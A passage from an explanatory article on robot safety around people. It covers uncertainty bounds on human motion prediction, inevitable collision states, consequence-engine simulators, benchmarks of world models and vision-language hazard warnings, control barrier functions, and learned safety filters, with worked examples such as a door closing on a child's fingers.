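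Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone accepted only plans with a predicted collision probability of 1% or less. Lu, Bui and colleagues have since worked on making such predictions fast enough for places where a robot meets several people at once, such as grocery shops and care homes (*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, 2026).

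The weakness is that the robot becomes cautious only after the person does something unexpected. If they are far apart, the robot still has time to respond, but at arm's length the first unexpected step may cause a collision. So the robot also needs to keep a minimum distance that doesn't depend on how confident it is in its prediction.

### Error bounds from recorded data

Neural networks usually make predictions without estimating how wrong they might be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds an error bound to any predictor. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to decide how far a robot should stay from each predicted position.

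Suppose engineers have recordings of 99 people that they did not use to train the predictor. For each person, they measure the distance between the predicted and true positions two seconds later, then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. They use the 95th error, say 0.8 metres, as the bound. If the next person is drawn from the same population, that person's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the bound. In general, with *k* recordings and an accepted failure probability *δ*, the bound is the error at rank (*k* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up.

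The robot can now avoid a disc with a radius of 0.8 metres around the predicted position, instead of the 3.2 metres the person could cover in two seconds. A poor predictor gives a larger disc, but the 95% still holds.

A robot has to avoid the person at every moment of its plan, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the accepted failure probability among the moments. With 12 moments and a total of 5%, each moment is allowed a 1 in 240 chance of failure, and any finite bound requires at least 239 recordings. A one-in-a-million chance of failure at even a single moment would require at least 999,999.

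The 95% is an average over everyone the robot meets. If three people in every hundred are children who suddenly run, the bound could fail for all of them and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also holds only if the recorded people resemble the people the robot will meet, so engineers who calibrate a robot in an office lose it if they sell the robot to a nursery.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot's movements do not change what people do, which Lindemann and colleagues say is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain how this assumption can fail. Engineers record pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car and calculate a small error bound, which lets the car drive faster. Pedestrians react differently to a faster car, so the recordings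 no longer show how they behave.

Their remedy is to change the car's behaviour in small steps. The car starts with a bound that is certainly large enough, such as 2 metres, and the engineers record how people respond. They calculate a new bound, add an allowance for how much the next plan could change people's behaviour, and repeat. The allowance requires a limit on how strongly people react to the car, which is hard to measure in a street. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) instead simulates people's reactions to each plan and recalculates the bounds, so its protection depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

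### Why nobody can promise that a robot will never hit anyone

Thierry Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, argues that no method of prediction can rule out collisions with people. His *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007) sets out what a robot must consider to move safely.

A robot must consider its own dynamics. If it is moving at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If it is heading for a wall closer than that, braking won't prevent a collision.

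A robot must also consider how other things will move. If a trolley rolls towards it at speed *w* and never stops, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is going as fast as the trolley. The gap it needs is (*v* + *w*)²/(2*a*), where *v* is the robot's initial speed and *a* is the rate at which it brakes and then speeds up in reverse. A robot that moves at 1 metre a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs a gap of 1.35 metres if the trolley is moving at 1.6 metres a second.

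Finally, the robot must look far enough ahead. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) describes a robot inside a rubbish compactor. Suppose the plates will meet in 5 seconds and the robot needs 3 seconds to reach the exit. If it hasn't started for the exit within 2 seconds, it can't escape, even though the plates won't meet for another 3. Fraichard calls this an inevitable collision state. A robot that looks only 2 seconds ahead will notice the plates too late. It must also consider all the obstacles together, because dodging one plate may put it in the path of another.

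A robot with a complete forecast could avoid all such states, but no such forecast exists for people. If the robot relies on a single predicted path, it can guarantee safety only while the person follows that path. If it allows for everything the person could do, the area the person could reach eventually fills the room, and every state leads to a possible collision. If it uses probabilities, it can make a collision unlikely but cannot rule one out. Fraichard concludes that absolute safety is impossible among people.

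Several museum tour-guide robots spent long periods in crowds without any noticeable collision problems, even though Fraichard found that each robot's methods ignored at least one of his conditions. Some treated walking visitors as stationary objects. He conjectured, provocatively by his own account, that the visitors had done all the avoiding and that the robots could have hit blind visitors. He offered no measurements, but the cafeteria trial also suggests that robots in crowds depend heavily on people's help.

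### At rest when the collision happens

A robot can't guarantee that it will never collide, so Fraichard proposes a weaker guarantee that it can meet, which he calls passive motion safety. If a collision happens, the robot will already be at rest. The robot only has to look ahead until it could stop, as it does when it keeps a protective separation distance, so the reachable set stays small. Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, adds that if everyone and everything in a place met the same guarantee, there would be no collisions.

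A household robot could apply this when closing a door. Suppose the door swings shut at 40 degrees a second, travels another 16 degrees after the robot detects a hand, and traps fingers when it is open 20 degrees. The robot can stop the door in time until it reaches 36 degrees. From there, the door takes 0.4 seconds to reach 20 degrees, and a hand moving at 2 metres a second can cover 80 centimetres. The robot therefore has to check, as the door passes 36 degrees, that no hand is within 80 centimetres of the gap. If it instead considered everywhere a child's hand could go during the full 90-degree swing, it would have to allow for 4.5 metres of movement and would never close a door with a child in the room. The robot doesn't have to guess what the child intends, but it does have to see both sides of the door.

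A robot can still be dangerous when it is at rest. The e-scooter rider in San Francisco was hurt by running into a stationary Zoox robotaxi. A robot that stops suddenly in front of a jogger also meets the guarantee, even if the jogger then runs into it. Fraichard describes a stronger version, passive friendly safety, in which the robot stops early enough for the other party to stop or swerve, but this protects only people who notice the robot and can react. A humanoid at rest can still topple over, and a pan it has dropped keeps falling. The guarantee also covers only the robot's decisions. Fraichard assumes that the robot's sensors, software and brakes work correctly, so the guarantee does not protect a person the robot has failed to detect.

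### Letting the robot touch people

Some tasks are impossible if the robot must avoid all contact. Salvini and colleagues argue that contact is unavoidable in a dense crowd, and may even be desirable if it lets a robot move with the crowd. A robot that helps someone put on a jacket has to work a few centimetres from their arm.

Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, built a planner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for this task. It counts a movement as safe if the robot avoids the person or if any collision would be gentle. The planner limits

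(1 + *e*) × *μ* × (difference in velocity)

Here *e* measures how much the two bodies bounce apart, and *μ* is the combination of the two masses used to calculate contact forces. The robot may therefore touch an arm if the two are moving at nearly the same velocity.

The planner learns how the person's hand moves and predicts a region that should contain it, allowing for uncertainty. Crowe (2021), in *Researchers develop human-aware motion planning algorithm*, gives the example of a person who might move up or down while being dressed. The planner looks for a movement that is safe in both cases, and such a movement is much easier to find if gentle contact is allowed.

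Li and colleagues compared the planner that allowed contact with a version that had to avoid all contact. On their project page, they report that the planner that allowed contact was much more efficient with an armhole of 8 or 8.5 centimetres. The two were about equally efficient at 9 centimetres, so allowing contact helps when space is tight.

The planner is proven to keep the person safe with high probability, but only under strong assumptions. The proof assumes that the person always reacts the same way to the same situation and never gets hurt while the robot is standing still. In the experiments, the researchers also used a smaller allowance for uncertainty than the proof requires, because the full one would have kept the robot from finishing. They measured efficiency and relied on earlier work by others for tests of the safety guarantee.

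The limit on impact covers brief blows but not steady squeezing. A sleeve caught on a thumb can bend it back even when the robot moves very slowly, so a dressing robot also needs a limit on how hard it pulls. Many dressing robots don't predict the person's movements. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) notes that most research on the task has assumed the person's arm stays still.

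## Can a robot foresee what its own action will do?

A robot that pushes a door shut has to predict what the door will do, as well as where a nearby child will go. The mathematics is easy. A door is a rigid panel that turns on its hinges, so when it is open by an angle *θ*, the gap between door and frame at a distance *d* from the hinge is

2*d* sin(*θ*/2)

Suppose the door is 90 centimetres wide and a child's fingers are in the gap 3 centimetres from the hinge. As the door closes, the gaps shrink:

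| Door open by | Gap at the fingers | Gap at the door's free edge |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4.2 cm | 127 cm |
| 40° | 2.1 cm | 62 cm |
| 20° | 1.0 cm | 31 cm |
| 5° | 0.3 cm | 8 cm |

A small child's finger is about a centimetre thick, so the hinge gap grips it while the door is still 20 degrees open. The gap at the handle edge is then 31 centimetres wide. A robot that checks only the gap next to its gripper will therefore not detect the danger before the child is injured.

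Which gaps are dangerous also depends on which way the door is moving, so the robot can't rely on one fixed list for each door. Closing the door narrows the gaps at the hinge and the free edge, while opening it narrows the space between the door and the wall behind it, where a child may be standing.

To use the formula, the robot has to recognise that the panel is a door, find the line it turns on, and know what is in the gap. A sliding door can look much the same but moves differently. The gap may also be out of sight. A robot that pushes a door shut stands on the side the door opens into, where the panel and hinges hide the gap.

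Engineers can let a robot foresee the effects of its actions by writing a simulator, or by training a network on recordings to predict what happens next.

### Trying each action in a simulator

Engineers wrote the consequence engine, the simulator Winfield gave the two robots that kept dodging to the same side. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes a version that repeats the same cycle about twice a second.

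At the start of each cycle, the engine receives tracking data on the position and heading of its own robot and of everything that moves nearby. It then simulates each of a set of possible next actions, such as driving to different points on a grid, for roughly the next 10 seconds. Because the simulation includes the walls and the other robots, the engine can predict that another robot will turn away from a wall, meet a third one and swerve into the path its own robot was going to take.

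The engine then gives each action a score for how much progress it makes towards the goal. If another robot comes within 22 centimetres at any point in the simulation, the engine typically subtracts 100 times the highest progress score. So if the best action is worth 1 point, a dangerous one gets −99 or less. The robot starts the action with the highest final score, and half a second later the cycle begins again.

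Under this scoring, if every action leads to danger, all of them lose the same number of points, so the robot picks the one that makes the most progress. Its infrared sensors still steer it away from anything within a few centimetres, but a household robot in this position would usually do better to stop.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of 10 seconds each. To stay within this time limit, the engine ignored robots that were far away. Simulating further ahead would not necessarily have helped. Errors build up over time, and in a long enough simulation nearly every action ends in a near miss, so the robot would freeze, as robots do in crowds.

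### Five robots in a corridor

To test the engine, Blum and colleagues sent a small wheeled robot along a model corridor, 2.2 metres long and a metre wide, in which five other robots were driving around. The five stood in for people too absorbed in their phones to look where they are going. The robot completed 54 runs with the engine and, for comparison, 54 without it, relying on the infrared sensors alone.

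With the engine, the average share of time that another robot spent within the 22-centimetre safety radius fell from 25.2% to 2.0%. The robot's average trip grew from 1.93 to 2.65 metres and from 19.6 to 31.6 seconds, because it went around the other robots or waited for them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler method. The infrared sensors were designed to prevent collisions, which they did, not to keep other robots 22 centimetres away. A robot that turned or stopped whenever something came within 30 centimetres, without predicting anything, would have been a better test of whether prediction was necessary.

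The engine also had unusually good information. A motion-capture system outside the corridor tracked every robot, so the engine's robot didn't have to detect anything with its own camera. The simulator also ran the same control software as the five robots whose movements it was predicting, and a robot predicting pedestrians would have no equivalent. Even so, the predictions were imperfect. When the researchers repeated the experiment in simulation, another robot was within the safety radius only 0.3% of the time. They attribute the higher figure with real robots to differences between the simulator and reality.

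### A robot that dithers

A robot can also use predictions of what its actions will do to protect someone from a danger it did not create. Winfield, Blum and Liu tested this in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), with one robot as the rescuer and another standing in for a person. The second robot drove straight towards an imaginary hole in the floor that it could not detect.

If its choice of action would make no difference to the walker's safety, the rescuer protected itself. Otherwise, it chose the action that left the walker safest, even if this risked a collision. The rescuer drove into the walker's path, making the walker swerve and miss the hole every time.

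The researchers then added a second walker and timed the runs so that the rescuer would detect both at about the same time. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that in 33 runs, the rescuer saved one walker 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the 14 failures, it had enough time to save one walker, but it set off towards one, detected the other, changed course and reached neither in time.

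The rescuer may have predicted correctly throughout and still failed because it kept reconsidering its choice. It would probably have saved more walkers if it had stuck with one unless the other was clearly a better choice. A household robot could switch back and forth in the same way between steadying a pan that is about to fall and backing away from a child.

### What the simulator leaves out

A consequence engine could deal with the door quite easily if engineers added the panel, the hinge and the child's hand to its simulator. The simulator could then calculate the gap for each possible push.

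Blum and colleagues argue that a robot with a simulator can discover hazards as they arise, so its designers don't have to think of them all beforehand. This advantage applies only to hazards that follow from what is in the simulator. The researchers wrote every wall and robot into theirs by hand. If a simulator has no hinges, it will predict that the push is safe. Designers still have to list the relevant objects and physical laws, though that list is probably shorter than a list of possible accidents.

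### Learning to predict from recordings

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. The consequence engine's simulator is one that people wrote, but most current research uses networks that learn. Such a network usually compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, *z*, and predicts what the list will be after an action *a*:

*z*(next) = *f*(*z*, *a*)

During training, the software compares each prediction with what the camera recorded next and adjusts *f* to reduce the error. To look several steps ahead, the robot uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so small errors can grow. Another network can then estimate whether a predicted state is harmful. Latent safety filters, for example, learn to predict outcomes such as an object toppling over.

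A network trained on recordings of many doors can learn how they swing without anyone writing an equation for hinges. But if all the recordings are harmless, it may not learn what happens to a finger in the gap. It also needs examples of harm, and engineers can't get those by having robots close doors on children's fingers. They can use dummies or simulated hands instead, but then the predictions depend on how realistic the substitutes are.

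Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested eight vision-language-action models in simulation, including two based on world models, UniVLA and VLA-JEPA. They trained the models on their own collection of 19,664 demonstrations, all free of collisions. In one group of tasks, a robot arm had to work around a human hand holding an object. Any collision or other safety violation ended the trial and counted as a failure. The table shows the percentage of trials in which five of the models finished the task safely:

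| Model | Hand still | Hand moving | Unfamiliar object and hand posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 55 | 59 | 51 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51 | 55 | 50 |
| VLA-JEPA (world model) | 45 | 53 | 47 |
| UniVLA (world model) | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 21 | 0 |

The models based on world models did no better than the best of the others. This is weak evidence against world models, because the eight models differ in many other ways. The benchmark also scores only the movement, so it can't show whether a model failed to predict a collision or predicted it and carried on.

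Most failures did not involve a collision. With unfamiliar objects and postures, π0.5 failed in nearly half of its trials but collided in only 10%. Cui and colleagues found that models often stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene completed 87% of the trials without a single collision, so safe movement was possible in most trials.

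π0.5 seems to have learned more than a set of routes. When the researchers took the obstacles away, it went straight to its target instead of repeating the detours in its training data. But it collided more often when objects were in new places, as furniture and other things in a home often are. In tasks with clutter on a table, rearranging the objects raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%.

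Another part of the benchmark tests prediction without movement. A model receives a still image and an instruction, and must decide whether carrying out the instruction would be safe. When the danger depended on physics, RoboBrain 2.0 rejected 40% of the dangerous instructions and RynnBrain rejected 72%. The score counts only dangerous instructions, so a model that rejected everything would get 100%.

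### Can a vision-language model give a warning in time?

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images. It is usually trained on a huge amount of text and pictures, so it may already have learned that doors can crush fingers. Some researchers therefore want to use one to monitor the robot's camera images and raise an alarm.

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three open models on 25 recordings from mobile robots driving through buildings and outdoor crowds. The models received between 2 and 32 recent images at a time, sometimes with data on the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, and had to label each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The researchers worked out the correct labels mainly from distance measurements. For one robot, a situation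 was unsafe if the robot had touched something or the nearest pedestrian was less than 0.6 metres away.

The most accurate of the 96 set-ups labelled 73.4% of the 34,912 images correctly. A program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No set-up recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images.

The models were better at warning before an unsafe event. The recordings contained 86 such events, and two set-ups gave some kind of warning before 84 of them. But these set-ups labelled only 54% and 57% of all images correctly, so they probably also gave many false alarms.

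Farooq and colleagues also measured whether the warnings were timely. A warning counted as timely if it came no more than five seconds before the last moment when the robot could still react and brake, and no later than that moment. The best set-up gave a timely warning for 19 of the 86 events. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11, and not at all for 7.

The models may have done badly partly because the researchers asked them to recognise "extreme proximity" without saying what distance that meant. All three were also fairly small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In any case, a robot with a laser scanner doesn't need a language model to detect that something is half a metre away. A language model would be more useful for recognising dangers that the scanner can't measure, such as a hand in a closing gap.

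Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, tested models on household dangers of this kind. They collected causes of accidents, partly from American hospital reports, and made 438 videos of robots doing something hazardous at home. Some came from a physics simulator and the rest from a video generator. An alarm counted as timely if it came once the robot was visibly heading for an accident, and at least 0.2 seconds before the accident became unavoidable. The percentages of videos were:

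| System | Alarm too early | Timely alarm | Alarm late but before impact | No alarm before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| HD-Guard | 25 | 15 | 28 | 32 |

InternVL3.5-8B raised an alarm at some point in 97% of the videos, but the timing of its alarms makes that result less impressive. Every video contained a hazard, so a model that always raised an alarm at the start would have detected 100%. For the same reason, the benchmark can't measure how often a model would interrupt a robot that was doing nothing wrong. An early alarm is not always a mistake, though, because a situation can look dangerous before anybody moves, as when a toddler is next to an open door.

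Pu and colleagues built HD-Guard to respond faster than a large model could alone. A small model continuously checks images and labels them green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once, and a yellow label sends the images to a larger model that checks for danger. The average delay was 3.1 seconds, about half that of a large model used for comparison.

That is still far too slow for a door. A door that swings at 40 degrees a second closes from 90 degrees in 2.25 seconds, so it would be shut before the alarm. The robot could instead run the model before it starts to push, when a few seconds' delay matters little, and use a faster method to watch for a hand while the door is moving.

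The models failed both by missing objects and by reasoning badly about them. One Qwen3 model missed something relevant in 64.8% of cases where the danger was visible or depended on simple physics. Another had a reasoning failure rate of 45.6% on dangers that required it to work out a hidden cause. HD-Guard had no such reasoning failures, but its larger model received only the two latest images and in one case missed a danger because the evidence was in earlier ones. A robot with the same limitation could fail to account for a child who had just walked behind the door.

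*HomeSafeBench* (2025), a different benchmark with almost the same name, has models move through simulated homes and look for hazards. The best model had an F1 score, which reflects both missed hazards and false alarms, of about 35%. A person who did part of the test scored 98%.

### How often do the strongest models misread a simple scene?

The models in these warning tests were small or are now out of date. Newer ones are much better, but they still make mistakes on questions about pictures that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, including some of the strongest available in November 2026. The 544 questions come in groups of four similar ones. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

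The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They answered all four questions in a group correctly four times each for an average of 86% of the groups. A household robot needs this kind of consistency because it may have to judge thousands of scenes a day.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the model made a mistake about an object that overlapped another, had something drawn over it or was partly hidden, as fingers in a hinge gap usually are.

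More reasoning helped little with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of groups it answered without a mistake rose from 55% to 98% for mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. If the model has misread the picture, reasoning about it for longer does little to help.

A robot could ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This would correct many occasional mistakes, but roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Asking a second model may not help, because both can fail on the same question, just as a camera and a laser scanner can both miss a child behind a door. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

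These figures exaggerate how often a model would misread an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People also made mistakes, correctly answering the original question in about 91% of the groups. But in the larger pool the questions came from, people did best on images, where the models did worst.

Some visual tasks are much harder for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks that require looking carefully at one part of a picture after another, such as counting its separate regions. A robot has to look in much the same way to follow a cord across a crowded table. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 items, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may well do better.

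### The cord and the pitcher

To foresee the accident in Tsai and colleagues' example of the desk lamp, a robot has to follow the lamp's cord, notice that it is looped around the pitcher's handle, and predict what will happen when the lamp moves. Suppose the cord has 10 centimetres of slack and the pitcher stands 5 centimetres from the edge of the table. If the robot pulls the lamp straight towards that edge, the pitcher stays still for the first 10 centimetres and reaches the edge after 15.

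The remedy depends on where the robot went wrong. If it hasn't noticed the loop, it needs a better view or better image recognition, and a perfect physics simulator won't help. If it has noticed the loop but still pulls the pitcher off the table, it may have predicted the effect wrongly, failed to turn the prediction into a limit on its movement, or ignored the limit.

Tsai and colleagues' paired test, with the cord looped around the handle in one run and free in the other, helps tell these faults apart. The tester records whether the robot's restrictions on its own movement changed between the runs and whether the pitcher moved. If the restrictions changed and the pitcher fell anyway, the robot had taken the cord into account but predicted or controlled the movement badly.

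If nothing changed, the robot either missed the loop or didn't account for it. To find out which, a tester could add a run in which someone tells the robot that the cord is around the handle. If the robot now protects the pitcher, it had probably failed to see the loop, but if it still pulls the pitcher down, it has a problem with prediction or control. This is harder to test in a network that turns images directly into movements, because it may have no separate list of restrictions to inspect, so the tester would have to compare the movements themselves.

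Tsai and colleagues offer the lamp as a thought experiment and have not published results for it. But the test would be easy to run and more informative than counting broken pitchers, since a robot may leave a pitcher standing only because it failed to pick up the lamp.

When the robot can't tell whether the cord is looped around the handle, Tsai and colleagues recommend that it treat this as unknown rather than assume the lamp is safe to move. It should then either move the lamp only in ways that are safe in both cases, such as keeping within the cord's slack, or get more information. It could look from another side, ask someone, or pull the lamp very slowly for a short distance and watch whether the pitcher moves. A test movement like this would be a bad way to check whether there is a finger in a door, because the test itself could injure the person.

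Another view does not always settle the question, because the effect of an action can depend on something that happened earlier. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse the cloth, but someone interrupts. Later, the owner asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint is left on it. A prediction based only on the current image could easily be wrong, and so could one based on a task list where the cloth is marked "cleaned".

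To test this, Tsai and colleagues suggest using washable paint and a replaceable piece of white fabric. The scene looks the same at the end of every run. In some runs the robot has checked that the cloth is clean, in others someone has interrupted the rinsing, and in the rest there is only a record that the cleaning was finished. The tester then measures how much paint ends up on the fabric. A robot that behaves the same way in all three cases is ignoring what happened before.

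Getting a better view can also have effects that the robot needs to predict. If it opens a door wider to go through and inspect the hinge gap from the other side, it narrows the space between the door and the wall, so it should first check that nobody is standing there.

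## What can override a dangerous movement, and what if stopping is dangerous too?

If a robot predicts that a closing door will crush a child's fingers, the prediction protects the child only if it can change what the motors do. In many robots, a separate component called the safety filter makes that change. It sits between the motors and the task controller, the software that works out how to do the chore. The filter passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces dangerous ones, often with the closest safe command.

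Because the filter is separate, engineers can check it without understanding the task controller, which may be a neural network with billions of parameters. The same filter can work with a conventional planner or a person steering by remote control. But the filter needs a rule that can separate safe commands from dangerous ones many times a second.

### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function provides one such rule. In its simplest form, it limits how fast a robot and a person may approach each other:

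closing speed ≤ *k* × (gap − minimum gap)

If the gap is 1.0 metre, the minimum is 0.4 metres and *k* is 1 per second, the speed limit is 0.6 metres a second. The limit falls to 0.3 metres a second at a gap of 0.7 metres, and to zero at 0.4 metres. A robot that always moves at the limit towards someone standing still is 22 centimetres from the minimum gap after one second and 8 centimetres from it after two, but never reaches it.

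The filter restricts only movement towards the person. If the task controller commands a speed of 1.0 metre a second straight at them from a metre away, the filter cuts the speed to 0.6. If it commands the same speed at 60 degrees to that line, the gap closes at only 0.5 metres a second, so the filter changes nothing.

In the general version, engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only commands that keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −*kh*. For the door, *h* could be the number of degrees it can still close before the hinge gap grips a finger, which happens when the door is 20 degrees open. With a hand in the gap and *k* at 1 per second, the door could close at up to 40 degrees a second when it is 60 degrees open, but only 10 when it is 30 degrees open.

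The constant *k* has to suit the robot's brakes, because a robot moving at the limit has to slow down at *k* times its speed. If *k* is 10 and the robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second, it has to brake at 10 metres per second squared. A robot that can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared would overshoot the boundary, so at that speed its *k* should be no more than 2.5. A very small *k* is safe but makes the robot slow down long before it needs to.

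The person's speed counts too. If someone a metre away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, and the gap may close at no more than 0.6 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 1.0 metre a second or faster. If the robot has its back to a wall, no command satisfies the rule.

### Using the person's actual movement

The usual way to apply ISO's separation formula assumes the person is always walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses the person's measured speed and acceleration instead.

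The software calculates what would happen if the robot had to brake now, and repeats this 500 times a second. It assumes that the robot would carry on for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, while the person kept accelerating at their current rate. The barrier *h* is the smallest predicted gap between the robot and the person, minus a 25-centimetre margin. The smallest gap can come before the robot has stopped, for example if the person is already backing away.

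The researchers tested two versions of the filter. One let the robot arm dodge freely, and the other made it slow down and stay near its planned route. They compared both with the usual speed limit in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements:

| Method | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| New barrier, free to dodge | 994 | 63% |
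| New barrier, kept near the route | 789 | 93% |

Under the usual limit, the arm hardly moved while someone was nearby. The version that could dodge was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its target points and swung into the person's workspace. An arm that dodges one person may hit a shelf or a second person, so the version that stays near its route is probably the better choice, even though slower. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from measuring acceleration, because the new barrier was also designed without the assumption that the person is always approaching.

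In tests with a real arm, the predicted gap still fell below the 25-centimetre margin when the person moved quickly towards the robot. The arm could not reverse at once, so it braked and then backed away. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases. A calculation shows why it may be needed. Suppose an arm is moving at 1.0 metre a second towards a stationary hand and is as close to it as the barrier allows. If the hand suddenly accelerates towards the arm at 3 metres per second squared, they meet after about 0.4 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.3 metres a second.

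The software brakes as hard as the motors allow when no command satisfies the barrier. If it can't finish its calculation in time, it repeats the previous command for 2 milliseconds. This happened in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour.

### Finding the point of no return

Braking only helps if it starts early enough. Reachability analysis identifies the states from which a robot can no longer avoid harm. In Fraichard's example, a robot in a rubbish compactor is in such a state once it no longer has time to reach the exit.

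For the door, the state has to include both the angle and the speed. The robot in the earlier example takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows the door at 200 degrees per second squared. If the door is closing at *ω* degrees a second, it travels another 0.3*ω* + *ω*²/400 degrees before it stops. With a finger in the hinge gap, the robot has to start reacting before the door reaches these angles:

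| Closing speed | Angle at which it is too late |
|---|---|
| 20° a second | 27° |
| 40° a second | 36° |
| 60° a second | 47° |

A robot that checked only the angle would treat a door 40 degrees open as safe at any speed, but if the door is closing at 60 degrees a second, the robot can no longer prevent injury to the finger.

Few problems have such a simple formula, so software usually works backwards from the harm. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the standard equation:

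*V*(*s*) = min{ *ℓ*(*s*), max *V*(next state) }

Here *ℓ*(*s*) is the safety margin in state *s*, which is negative if the harm has already happened. The maximum is over all the actions the robot could take. *V*(*s*) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always chooses the best action. If *V*(*s*) is negative, the harm is unavoidable. The software starts with a guess for *V* and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

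An exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because the software needs a value for every combination of positions and speeds. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so with 100 possible values for each, there are 10²⁴ combinations.

A backup controller avoids most of this work. The filter checks whether one prepared manoeuvre, such as hard braking, would still work after the next command, rather than considering everything the robot could do. The command goes through if the manoeuvre would still work; otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it still can. For the door, the filter would check before each small push that braking afterwards could still stop the panel above 20 degrees. This method is more cautious than a full reachability analysis because it can intervene when some other manoeuvre might still have worked a moment later.

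### Preventing a spill

It is easy to define a collision by distance, but much harder to write a formula for whether sweets are about to fall out of a bag. Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter learns to predict such spills from camera images.

To build one, they recorded a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles 1,300 times. In 1,000 recordings the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled some sweets. A world model learned to predict the result of each movement. People marked the images in which sweets had spilled, and a second network learned to recognise these. The software then estimated *V*, the same quantity as in reachability analysis, by practising inside the world model, so it needed no further spills on a real table.

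The finished filter checks each command 15 times a second. If the world model predicts that the next state will be too close to an unavoidable spill, the filter replaces the command with the movement it rates safest.

The researchers tested the filter on a task controller that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so its training included no spills. Without the filter, the controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in three of these only one Skittle fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. When a person steering the arm tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter blocked the movement.

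In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one run, the filter detected at step 14 that the blocks would inevitably fall, when they had only begun to tip. The network that detected fallen blocks reacted only at step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task safely more often.

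The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The image network probably recognised the M&M's bags as similar, while the world model had learned how a different material moves. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the spill detector and the estimate of *V* can all be wrong. It also can't protect against an outcome the world model has never learned to predict. The filter is therefore promising for preventing spills but much riskier for protecting fingers, because engineers can't record real injuries for the world model to learn from.

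### Rules that depend on the scene

Whether a movement is safe can also depend on what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues describe a semantic safety filter, which considers what objects are as well as where they are. It restricted a robot arm's movements differently when the arm held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. In a kitchen, it stopped the arm from microwaving a metal cup and from setting an aerosol can down on the hob.

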